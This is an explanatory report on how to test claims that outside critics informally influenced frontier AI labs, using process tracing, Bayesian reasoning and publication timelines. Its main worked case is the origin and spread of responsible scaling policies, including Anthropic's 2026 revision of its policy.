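# How to tell whether informal outside influence changed a frontier AI lab's decision

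## What a claim of influence says and how it can be tested

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. The AI safety community consists of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forum writers concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, many of them outside the labs. People in this community often say, sometimes with pride and sometimes as an accusation, that an essay, a friendship or a stretch of public criticism changed what a lab did. These claims are hard to check because labs make most of their decisions in private and a decision can have several causes.

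Informal influence here means an effect on a lab's decision by people with no legal, contractual or ownership power over it. By contrast, a regulator acting under a statute can fine a company or forbid a product, a court can order it to stop, and an investor with enough votes can replace its directors. Managers who ignore them face a penalty set out beforehand in a law or contract, and anyone who later wants to know why the lab gave way can look for the order, vote or clause. Managers can ignore advice from an essayist or a friend of the chief executive without facing a predetermined penalty, and if they follow it, there may be no document that records why.

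Some people hold both formal and informal power. A donor who also sits on a lab's board uses formal power when she votes and informal power when she forwards an article to a colleague. Informal influence can also work through formal power. If campaigners persuade a legislature to pass a law and the lab obeys it, the campaigners informally influenced the legislature, and the lab responded to legal power.

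### What counts as influence

Political scientists have met the same problem in studying lobbyists. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the available methods and starts from Jack Nagel's 1975 definition of influence as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Showing that an outcome matched someone's preferences is therefore not enough to show influence. If someone wanted a lab to delay a release, and the lab delayed it because a data centre failed, she had no influence on the delay.

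Nagel's definition refers to preferences and does not require the actor to do anything visible. Dür's example is European farm policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how the farm lobbies would react to any reform it might propose. Similarly, a lab's managers might shelve a plan because they expect safety researchers to protest, and there may be no meeting or letter to find.

Nagel's definition also excludes effects that a person didn't want. If a researcher publishes a warning about a dangerous technique and engineers at a lab use it as a recipe, she has changed the lab's conduct against her wishes, but Nagel would not call that influence. People who blame the safety community for what labs do often have this sort of effect in mind, so covering both credit and blame requires the wider notion of an effect on a decision. Credit and blame both require showing causation.

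Preferences are hard to establish. Dür and De Bièvre (2008) point out in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that people who are bargaining have reason to exaggerate their demands. For example, a critic who called for a year's delay and got a month may have wanted only a month.

### Five different claims

"Her work influenced the lab" can mean any of five things:

1. Exposure: someone at the lab met the idea.
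2. Access: the author of the idea could talk or write to people who take decisions there.
3. Persuasion: at least one of those people came to believe something new because of it.
4. Decision: the lab did something that it would otherwise not have done, or did it at another time or in another form.
5. Result: the change at the lab made a difference in the world outside.

The order is only rough. Managers can change a decision because they fear bad press, without believing the criticism, and an idea can reach a lab through a published paper whose author never meets anyone there. But evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, and both scholars and advocates have been tempted to stop at the earlier claims. Dür and De Bièvre complain that part of the research on European interest groups examined who gets access to decision-makers but not who influences them. They also distinguish two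 kinds of political outcome, the official position that a public authority takes and what it then carries out. A lab's decision and its result differ in much the same way.

An invented case shows how a claim of influence can go beyond the evidence. In March an independent researcher publishes an essay proposing that labs hold back every finished model for sixty days while outside testers try to misuse it. Engineers at one lab share the essay with each other. In May she has lunch with the lab's head of policy, who writes to her afterwards that she has convinced him. In November the lab announces a testing period of thirty days. The foundation that pays her salary then tells its donors that her work led the lab to adopt outside testing and made its models safer.

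The foundation has good evidence of exposure from the engineers' messages, and of access from the lunch. The email is evidence that she persuaded one man, though he may only have been polite. None of this is evidence that she changed the decision. The foundation does not know who made it, whether the head of policy had a say, or what the lab was planning in February. It also has no evidence about the result, since the testers may have found nothing, or the lab may have ignored what they found. Verbs like "informed", "shaped" and "contributed to" make it easy to move from a weaker claim to a stronger one, because they can describe any of the five claims without specifying which is meant.

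### Rival explanations

A rival explanation is another cause that would have produced the same decision without the claimed influence. Five of them come up again and again with labs. In the invented case they would look like this:

- Commercial interest: large customers had asked for proof of testing, or a later release suited the sales calendar.
- Legal or government pressure: the lab's lawyers expected a new rule, or officials had begun to ask questions.
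- An incident: somebody had misused an earlier model, and managers wanted to avoid a repetition.
- Staff who already agreed: employees had wanted outside testing for years and shared the essay because it put their own view well.
- Independent invention: someone at the lab had the same idea unaided, which is quite likely when other industries already test products before sale.

Of these, staff who already agreed pose the biggest problem for claims about the safety community's influence. An employee who shares the community's concerns will read its essays, attend its events and have friends in it, because people tend to form ties with others who think alike (sociologists call this homophily). That contact leaves the same evidence whether or not the community influenced the decision.

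### Why influence is hard to observe

Dür names three obstacles to measuring the influence of lobbyists, and all of them apply to labs.

Influence can run through several channels. Lobbyists approach policy-makers directly, work on public opinion, or help choose who the decision-makers are. Businesses also have what political scientists call structural power, because governments know that firms could withhold or move their investments and take their wishes into account. At the invented lab, the researcher might have had lunch with a manager, drawn newspaper attention to the issue, or recommended a former student for a job on the safety team. Scarce engineers who might refuse to work for a reckless employer have something like structural power. Even if an investigator obtained all the emails about the lunch, they would not show whether the former student had influenced the decision.

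Opposing pressure hides influence too. The researcher asked for sixty days and the lab chose thirty, but if the sales department had been pressing for none, the researcher may have had considerable influence. Even when a group fails to move a decision toward what it wants, it may have prevented a worse one. When public opinion pushes the same way as the group, the group gets too much credit.

Lobbyists can act when officials set an agenda, make a decision, or carry it out. Dür imagines a scholar who sees hardly any lobbying as a European directive passes and concludes that interest groups were powerless, when they had shaped the draft before the Commission approved it. A lab's final meeting may likewise show little outside involvement because outsiders had already settled which options would be considered. Or outsiders may influence only a later stage, when the lab chooses its testers and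 decides what those testers may see.

Dür compares three methods for measuring influence. Researchers can ask participants and observers who was influential (attributed influence), measure how close the outcome came to what each group wanted (preference attainment), or follow the steps from cause to outcome within a single case (process tracing). Dür expects process tracing to find too little influence and preference attainment to find too much, so he recommends combining methods, though he leaves open what to do when they disagree.

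### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking each step the claim implies against the evidence. If the essay led to the thirty-day period, someone with a say over releases came across the proposal before November, and either that person or someone they told argued for it. The lab's plans would also have contained no such period until after that argument. Documents or witnesses could confirm or contradict each of these steps.

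One prominent example Dür cites is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the part that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, played in the passage of the Single European Act. In his summary, Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the presence of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its activity, which coincided with the relaunch of European integration in the mid-1980s. These are reasonable things to look for, but together they don't rule out that governments already agreed with the group. Governments that already wanted a single market would also have met industrialists who wanted one, and would have adopted similar ideas at about the same time.

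The value of a piece of evidence depends on what its absence would imply and on whether rival explanations also predict it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) uses these criteria to sort evidence into four tests, building on categories from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Effect of a pass on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | Slightly weaker |
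| Hoop | Remains possible, without confirmation | Eliminated | Somewhat weaker |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, but alive | Substantially weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The invented lab gives an example of each. Its chief executive had followed the researcher on social media for a year, which is a straw in the wind. It makes the story only slightly more likely, because chief executives follow many people.

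A hoop test sets a condition that the claim must meet. The essay appeared in March, so if it was the cause, the lab cannot have settled on its testing period before then. If a draft from January already contains the thirty-day period, the claim fails, whatever the head of policy wrote in May. If no such draft exists, the claim passes but gains little support, because every other proposal that reached the lab before November passes the same test.

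A smoking gun would be minutes from October showing that the lab's leaders voted to release the next model without outside testing, heard the head of policy read out the researcher's argument, and then reversed their vote, giving that argument as their reason. Rival explanations can hardly account for this sequence. Failing to find such minutes would count only modestly against the claim, since the lab may not keep minutes or may not share them. Dür warns that when lobbying happens behind closed doors, a researcher who insists on seeing every link may wrongly conclude from a lack of sources that there was no influence.

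Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. In social science, a single item of evidence rarely does both, but several weaker tests together may reach the same standard. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes investigates the death of a racehorse trainer. Hoop tests eliminate two suspects, including the trainer himself, leaving the horse, against which Holmes has mostly straws in the wind. For the lab, an investigator would need the October minutes and evidence that rules out the rival explanations: a memo in which the sales department opposes any delay, legal advice that no rule was in prospect, an empty incident log, a February staff survey with a majority against outside testers, and no earlier internal paper that mentions such testers. This method can't rule out a cause that nobody thought of.

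The same clue can count as a different test depending on what the investigator already believes. The dead trainer in the story carried a surgical knife. If such a knife is exceptionally odd for a man in his position, it confirms that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is merely unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, if the lab's policy repeats a peculiar phrase from the essay, an investigator who knows that the phrase occurs nowhere else will treat it as a smoking gun. It is a smoking gun only for exposure, because a lab can borrow wording for a policy it had already decided to adopt.

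### The Bayesian form

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue for dropping the four categories because evidence confirms a claim by degrees. They instead use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a claim is true given the evidence. The rule needs three inputs. The prior is the probability that the claim is true before considering the evidence. The two likelihoods are the probabilities of finding that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false.

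Say that a former manager of the invented lab tells a journalist that the essay changed the lab's mind. Before this, an investigator gave the claim a probability of 30%. She thinks that a former manager would say such a thing with probability 0.6 if the influence was real and 0.2 if it was not. Then:

P(influence given the statement) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

In 100 such cases, the influence would be real in 30, and 18 of those would produce the statement. The statement would also appear in 14 of the 70 cases without influence. It would therefore be true in 18 of the 32 cases where it appears, or about 56%.

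The statement changes the odds only through the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2, which is three, so it raises the odds on influence from 3:7 to 9:7. Fairfield and Charman measure such ratios in decibels, by taking ten times the base-ten logarithm, and a ratio of three comes to a little under 5 decibels. They would reserve the word "decisive" for something like 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand, and they object to an earlier textbook illustration of a smoking gun in which the ratio was only four. By that standard, a friendly recollection from one former manager is useful evidence but does not settle the question.

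The prior should reflect what the investigator knew beforehand. A true base rate would require a collection of comparable lab decisions whose causes were already known. Without one, Fairfield and Charman accept several approaches: set a prior that reflects background knowledge as well as possible, give every explanation the same prior, repeat the calculation with several priors, or report only the ratio and let readers apply their own prior. The choice matters here because, on the same evidence, a sceptic who starts at 10% ends at 25%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%.

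To estimate each likelihood, the investigator assumes that an explanation is true and asks how surprising the evidence would then be. The evidence here is the former manager's statement, and his motives for making it can differ from one explanation to another. He has little reason to hide the influence if it was real, but even if it was not, he may prefer a story in which his old employer listened to its critics. An investigator who thinks people readily tell such stories might put the probability that he would make the claim without any influence at 0.4, which lowers the probability that the influence was real to 39%.

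The 0.2 also covers several different situations. Fairfield and Charman insist on spelling them out, because nobody can judge how likely a statement would be under "something else happened". Fairfield's research on a 2005 Chilean tax reform shows why. She argued that a public appeal to fairness during an election campaign forced the right-wing opposition to give up a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Informants told her that the government had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman put this evidence at 30 decibels against the rival theory that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, since the same institutions had produced no consensus before. They put it at 3 decibels against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005.

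The lab example changes in the same way when the rival explanations are considered separately. The 70% might be made up of 50% for commercial interest and 20% for staff who already agreed. The former manager might credit an essay with probability 0.08 if commercial interest drove the decision, and 0.5 if the staff already agreed. The weighted average is still 0.2 and the probability of influence is still 56%, but commercial interest has dropped from 50% to about 12%, while prior agreement has risen from 20% to 31%. The manager's statement is only 1.2 times as likely under influence as under prior agreement. That is less than one decibel of evidence, and one decibel is about the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably quantify.

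Counting retellings as independent evidence is another mistake. If the foundation's newsletter and a friend's podcast repeat the former manager's story, and an investigator gives each a likelihood ratio of three, the probability rises from about 56% to 92%. Each new item has to be judged given those already counted. Once a story is circulating, people are about as likely to repeat it whether or not it is true, so the probability should stay near 56%.

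All of this assumes that the explanations are mutually exclusive, but real causes often combine. Collier accepts in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman handle combinations of causes by listing them as separate explanations, so "mostly the essay, with some help from customers" becomes a candidate alongside "the essay alone". They concede that this requires exact definitions of words like "mostly", and that the method becomes unmanageable for all but fairly simple causal stories.

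Fairfield and Charman make a larger concession about the numbers themselves. In physics, a theory and a description of the instrument fix how probable each measurement is. No agreed procedure exists for interviews and memos, and if a range from 0.5 to 0.7 replaces 0.6, its endpoints are arbitrary too. Numbers may also make vague judgements look more precise than they are. The method takes a lot of work as well. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which had covered three other cases too. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) critically evaluates the approach, while *Understanding Bayesianism* (Charman, Fairfield and Bennett, 2021) takes a much more favourable view and answers doubts about how to apply it and whether it is worth the effort. Fairfield and Charman most warmly recommend a modest use, which is finding out where two people disagree, since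 a reader who rejects the 56% has to say whether she doubts the 30% or the former manager.

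## Timelines of when an idea was proposed and when a lab adopted it

Dates are the cheapest evidence about influence, and they can settle a claim early, because no proposal can cause a policy that predates it. Using dates well takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact idea, narrowly enough to tell whether a given document contains it.
2. Find the earliest dated statement of the idea by anyone, inside or outside a lab.
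3. Date each lab's adoption from the lab's own documents.
4. Compare the wording and structure of the proposal with those of the policy.
5. Look for private drafts and conversations from before publication.

The responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a good example because several of the people involved have talked about where it came from. An RSP is a lab's published policy linking levels of AI capability to the safeguards they require. "Scaling" means making models more capable, for instance by training them with more computing power. In the version of the history that favours the safety community, ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, proposed these policies, Anthropic adopted one, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others followed.

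### Which idea

Who came first depends on how broadly you state the idea. One broad version is that labs should test their models for dangerous abilities. Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, annotated excerpts from a talk among Anthropic's founders, remembered such tests starting in 2022. One of them, who had been on an early testing team, wondered whether the team had got the idea from Anthropic through a researcher who had joined the company a few months before. Another replied that the researcher had joined only in late 2022, after the testing had begun, which ruled out that route.

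A somewhat narrower idea is that the industry needs agreed rules for when to stop. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for public standards on "when an AGI effort should stop a training run" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than humans). This was seven months before ARC Evals published its proposal, but the sentence contains no thresholds and no promise.

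METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* is much more specific. A good policy, in METR's view, has five parts:

- Limits: which observations about a model would mean that further scaling is unsafe.
- Protections: which safeguards the lab needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how the lab will catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: whether the lab is prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections in time.
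- Accountability: how outsiders can verify that the lab keeps its word.

By this standard, a lab has adopted the idea when it publishes limits, protections tied to those limits, tests, and a statement of what it will do if the protections are not ready. Altman's sentence doesn't meet the standard, and neither does only testing models.

### Who came first

Anthropic (2023) gives 19 September 2023 as the effective date of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company later told the British government that the policy was published that day. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the same day as the date the policy was "proposed" and 15 October 2024 as the date it was enacted. A timeline that used the enactment date would place Anthropic's adoption about a year too late.

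ARC Evals published its account of responsible scaling on 26 September 2023. Its first footnote lists an Anthropic blog post among earlier discussions of the idea, so Anthropic clearly published first. Someone who looked only at publication dates would conclude that Anthropic invented the policy and ARC Evals, a nonprofit, wrote it up a week later.

Anthropic wrote in the policy that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals". Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. In its announcement, Anthropic recognised ARC Evals' "leadership in originating and spearheading" the framework. So by 19 September, the outside proposal already existed as unpublished work, and Anthropic knew about it.

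The people involved disagree somewhat about whose work it was. In a filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, a speaker who is evidently Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says that he and Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022. They began with a single cap on scaling that would hold until researchers solved certain safety problems. Stopping at one point and then starting again seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter security. Amodei thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a scheme that came from a competitor, so Christiano "went off and designed it".

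Chris Painter, METR's policy director, does not mention Amodei in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). He says METR worked out the first version of what to ask of companies in early 2023, with input from Christiano and other advisers. In 2023 METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Painter and Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy who has since moved to Anthropic, recalled in February 2026 that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

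These accounts place the work between late 2022 and September 2023, but they differ on Christiano's share. Amodei and METR's 2023 acknowledgement both give him a large part, Painter names him as one of several advisers, and Karnofsky mentions only working with METR. It is also unclear whether the work began in a conversation with the head of a lab. If it did, "outside influence" only partly describes what happened, since an insider and an outsider had the idea together, the outsider developed it, and the lab then adopted the result.

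The credit Anthropic gave a third party is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because Amodei's reason for letting a third party lead was also a reason to present the idea as a third party's. Such credit is usually strong evidence, since companies seldom give away credit for a good idea. Anthropic's credit is more convincing where it is specific. Anthropic wrote that it had developed its tests for autonomous replication (whether a model can copy itself and gather resources without human help) in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. That is good evidence that outsiders shaped the tests, but weaker evidence about who first thought of the thresholds.

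Amodei also misremembers the order of publication. He recalls that Christiano announced the concept and that Anthropic followed "within a month or two", but Anthropic published first. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a similar mistake when he interviewed an Anthropic co-founder in May 2024. He said that, as far as he knew, the company had released its policy the previous October, which would also put the lab after the nonprofit. Both mistakes fit the familiar story in which an outsider proposes an idea and a lab adopts it. Two mistakes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to take dates from documents rather than memory.

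### Wording, structure and drafts

Besides sharing a name, Anthropic's policy and METR's post both cover biological weapons and models that replicate on their own. Both separate the danger of using a model from the danger of having one. Under both, a lab that can't prevent misuse must not release the model, and a lab that can't prevent theft must not go on to build more capable ones.

METR's post doesn't sort models into levels, but Anthropic does. Its AI Safety Levels are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic also promised to define the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model.

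Some of the overlap would probably exist without any contact. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) escapes every safeguard on the lab's own service, so anybody who thinks about the problem for long will treat theft separately from misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised OpenAI for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training, which is much the same division, but the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI copied it.

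Arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing than general ideas are. Painter says that a report by RAND, a research institute, on securing model weights strongly influenced many companies' policies. RAND numbers its security levels, and SL3 is roughly the level that would keep out hacking groups without state backing. A lab could think of having several security levels on its own, but not of RAND's numbers.

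A timeline should also compare the versions that existed at the time. METR edited its post on 26 October 2023 because readers worried that it was offering these policies as a good substitute for regulation. It kept a link to the original and explained the change in a footnote. Anyone who compares Anthropic's September text with METR's current page is therefore partly using wording written a month later. The footnote also documents a small case of informal influence, with the objection, the change and the reason in one place, which labs rarely provide.

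Painter describes a 2024 METR document that sets out the common elements of at least three published policies and what each lab wrote about information security. But METR also advises many companies on drafting their policies, and Painter says companies with plenty of security expertise mostly want to know what is common in other companies' commitments. So when two policies share a clause, the second lab may have taken it from METR, from the first lab, or from the first lab through METR, and the texts alone don't show which.

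Early drafts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might show whether its design came from outside. One of Anthropic's founders thinks the policy has gone through more drafts than any other document at the company, and Amodei remembers writing at least one himself. A draft of his that had thresholds before Christiano worked out the design would support a joint origin. If Anthropic's first draft followed ARC Evals' structure closely and only later ones departed from it, that would support the view that the design came from outside. An investigator would need emails or file histories to date the drafts, since people revise old files without changing the date at the top.

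### What precedence proves

Checking which came first is a hoop test, meaning that it can rule out a claim of influence but can't confirm one. METR's post of 26 September can't have caused Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had published the policy on 19 September. Influence from ARC Evals' unpublished work remains possible, since Anthropic referred to that work when it published the policy. People who cite the post as the policy's origin make a claim that sceptics can easily refute without addressing the earlier work.

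How strongly an earlier proposal supports a claim of influence depends on how often one would exist even if the claim were false. Outsiders constantly publish proposals for labs. Suppose that when a lab makes a decision entirely on its own, there is a 90% chance that an outsider has already proposed something similar. If the lab took the idea from outside, the chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is less than half a decibel of evidence.

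Now suppose the idea is so specific that a lab acting alone would have an outside predecessor only one time in five. The ratio becomes 1/0.2 = 5, or about 7 decibels. Defining the idea narrowly therefore makes a match stronger evidence, but the investigator has to do it before looking at the policy. If she defines the idea afterwards, as whatever her favourite proposal and the policy have in common, she will find an impressive match every time.

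Even a narrow match can't rule out a common cause. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by several AI companies. METR noted that these included testing models for self-replication, and Anthropic wrote that its measures for current models overlapped substantially with them. Two groups that had both read the same announcement could publish similar documents a week apart without either influencing the other. In this case there is testimony that the two groups talked. For most later adopters the public evidence is weaker, so it is easier to assume that an earlier proposal caused a later policy just because it came first.

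### The later adopters

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | The UK's Technology Secretary asks leading labs for their safety policies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its account of RSPs |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK publishes the companies' answers |
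| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its RSP |

Amodei believes rivals copied Anthropic. In the founders' conversation, he says that "a few months" after Anthropic published its policy, the three most prominent AI companies had one. That is right for OpenAI, which took about three months, but Google DeepMind took eight. The person who annotated the conversation gave Anthropic only "a little credit" for the spread.

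There is also some evidence that the outside proposal had an influence. In September 2023, METR wrote that it was consulting several parties and that it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. By December, two did. A forecast that comes true is stronger evidence than a sequence of dates, because METR may have known which labs were already drafting policies. But it may equally have known that a government was asking for the same thing.

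Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked companies to cover nine areas. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists them, with "responsible capability scaling" first. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that this meant labs should set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. OpenAI responded with a document titled as an update for the summit, and its Preparedness Framework followed within two months.

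OpenAI had at least four possible reasons to act: METR's proposal, Anthropic's example, the British request, and its own earlier interest in rules for stopping. The British request explains the October document very well, since OpenAI wrote it in reply. The timing of the December framework fits all four reasons, and several of them may each have been enough to prompt it.

The request is also hard to separate from outside influence. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* drew on collaboration with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society groups. METR's first footnote cites a speech on responsible scaling by the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, so she was using the idea before METR published it. She compared it to a smoke alarm when speaking to reporters, according to The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety 'smoke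 alarm' at summit*, and called it "something that we call responsible capability scaling". That name is so close to "responsible scaling policy" that the phrase probably reached ministers from the people developing RSPs, though it could just as easily have come from Anthropic as from ARC Evals.

Anthropic gave the British government a different explanation for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from the one in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* opens by welcoming Britain's advocacy and saying that the company would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It then says, "This motivated the publication" of the RSP. An official could easily read "this" as British advocacy, but it could also refer to Anthropic's wish that others would follow. The British request came in the same month as the policy, so it is unlikely to be the origin of a document that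 went through so many drafts, although it may have affected when Anthropic published. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* gave the reason as the difficulty of measuring risks in such a fast-moving technology. These explanations can all be true, but a researcher who had found only one of them would have been too confident about it.

A company could answer the request without adopting the idea, so the seven companies listed on the government's web page can't be counted as seven adoptions in October 2023. The government's press release puts the number at six, leaving out Inflection. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an outside review of the answers, judged that none was close to adequate and that some were much better than others.

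Google DeepMind's framework shows why a timeline needs exact dates. On 30 May 2024, Anthropic's Nick Joseph told Wiblin that it had come out "like a week or so ago", which could mean just before or just after the Seoul summit that opened on 21 May. DeepMind dated its announcement 17 May, four days before the summit. The government could still have been a cause, since companies knew the summit was coming. Donelan spoke beforehand of "agreements that we broker" and of asking companies to go further, as the South China Morning Post (2024) reported.

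For the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the government's part is much clearer. The signatories, up to 20 by the time of Painter's talk in 2025, promised to publish policies of this kind, with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Painter said that many policies had appeared in the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning. Companies that had each been persuaded by METR's arguments, or by Anthropic's example, would not all have finished in the same week. The deadline explains why the policies appeared when they did, though their content goes back to the 2023 proposal.

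Legislators followed with California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. METR had hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would give regulators something to build on, and Karnofsky says this was one of the original goals, so the law matches a plan that proponents of those policies had stated in advance. But METR's first footnote cites a press release on responsible scaling from a California state senator, so at least one legislator was already interested before METR published. A lab that publishes a framework because California requires it is responding to legal power, regardless of who first had the idea.

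### The 2026 revision

In 2023, Anthropic originally and explicitly committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It told the British government that this was perhaps the most notable aspect of its scaling policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

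On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. The old pairing of capabilities with safeguards became a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and a Roadmap of safety goals that it may revise.

Karnofsky led the revision and says he had been pushing for it since February 2025. He argued that the next levels implied protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and that Anthropic could do this only by stopping for a long time while its rivals carried on. He also felt that the promise distorted risk assessment, because staff knew that finding a model dangerous could halt the company. He maintains that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs, but concedes that Anthropic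 was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

METR's 2023 text partly supports him. It lets a lab continue scaling if the lab believes other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risks and has exhausted other ways of preventing them. The lab must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking this exception and that its scaling is no longer safe. So METR made pausing the default, but not an unconditional requirement. Version 3.0 keeps a little of this. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it has to report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

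The retreat is weaker evidence than it looks that the outsiders' influence was shallow all along. A lab could have been sincerely persuaded in 2023 and changed its mind when circumstances changed, while one that only wanted good publicity might keep a promise forever if doing so required no sacrifice. Anthropic gave up its promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice, which fits two explanations. The company may have accepted the thresholds and the tests but never the most demanding clause, or the people who designed that clause may have come to think it a mistake.

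Karnofsky worked on both the proposal and the revision, which favours the explanation that the designers changed their minds, although by 2026 he was an employee defending his employer's decision. If he is right, he influenced the lab twice, first from outside and then from inside, and the retreat is not evidence that the original influence failed. This doesn't settle whether the policy changed what Anthropic did in the meantime. On the dates alone, outsiders can claim some credit for a promise to pause that lasted 29 months, and for thresholds and tests that remained after the promise ended.

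## Comparing what outsiders asked for with what labs did

A proposal that came before a lab's decision still has to resemble what the lab did. The preference attainment method measures that resemblance. An investigator writes down the group's requests before she looks at the outcome. She then scores each request, for instance 1 if the lab did what the group wanted, ½ if it did part of it, and 0 if it did none of it. Then she compares the total with a baseline, the score the group would have reached if it had never asked.

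The method suits the study of labs because it needs no access to private meetings. Dür points out that influence should be visible in the outcome whatever channel it worked through, so counting matches between requests and decisions can detect the effect of a private conversation between friends that process tracing would miss. But it counts coincidences just as readily, so a list of granted requests proves very little without a baseline.

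### One outcome, several scores

When a request includes a number, the investigator can measure how far the lab's position is from it. In a study that Dür reviews, Schneider and Baltz examined how four countries settled their positions on 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. They measured the distance from each interest group's ideal to the responsible ministry's first position, and then to the country's final position. They subtracted the second distance from the first and counted the difference as the group's influence.

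In the invented case from the start of this report, the researcher wanted sixty days of outside testing and the lab chose thirty. Her score depends on what the lab had planned in March, so the final policy alone isn't enough to calculate it. If the lab had planned no testing period, the gap between its position and her request shrank from sixty days to thirty, and she scores 30. If it had already planned thirty days, she scores zero. If it had planned forty-five, it moved away from her request and she scores −15.

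Knowing the lab's first position isn't enough to show whether the researcher had influence either. Suppose the lab planned thirty days, the sales department wanted none, and her arguments persuaded the lab to keep its plan. She scores zero, even though she affected the outcome. If the lab had planned none and added thirty days because a large customer insisted, she scores 30 for the customer's influence.

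One partial remedy is to ask what would have applied without an agreement, which scholars call the reversion point. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, found that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether they take this point into account. At the invented lab, the reversion point might be a release with no outside testing. Thirty days of testing would then look like a gain for the researcher, even if the lab had always intended to allow thirty.

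### Three measures of the same lobbyists

How much the choice of measure matters is clear from work on Swiss energy policy. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, invited 680 organisations to take part in a survey and got usable answers from 312. They measured influence in three ways:

- Self-perceived influence: each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale.
- Reputational influence: each organisation listed the others it thought influential, and the researchers counted the mentions.
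- Preference attainment: the researchers compared what organisations had requested in two public consultations, on 44 separate items, with the bills that parliament passed.

Self-perception and reputation agreed modestly. Organisations that thought themselves influential tended to get more mentions from others. Preference attainment showed no common trend with reputation and only a patchy one with self-perception.

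The relationship between budget and influence also depended on the measure. Oeri and colleagues sorted organisations into seven steps by their annual budget for political purposes and ran a separate regression for each measure. Each step up in budget went with about a quarter of a point more on the self-rating scale (self-perceived influence, coefficient +0.23), about 1.6 times as many mentions (reputational influence, +0.45) and about 5% lower odds of getting a request (preference attainment, −0.05). All three coefficients were statistically significant, but they lie on different scales, so only their signs are comparable. For a typical organisation outside business, the estimated chance of getting a request fell from roughly 68% at the lowest budget step to 61% at the highest.

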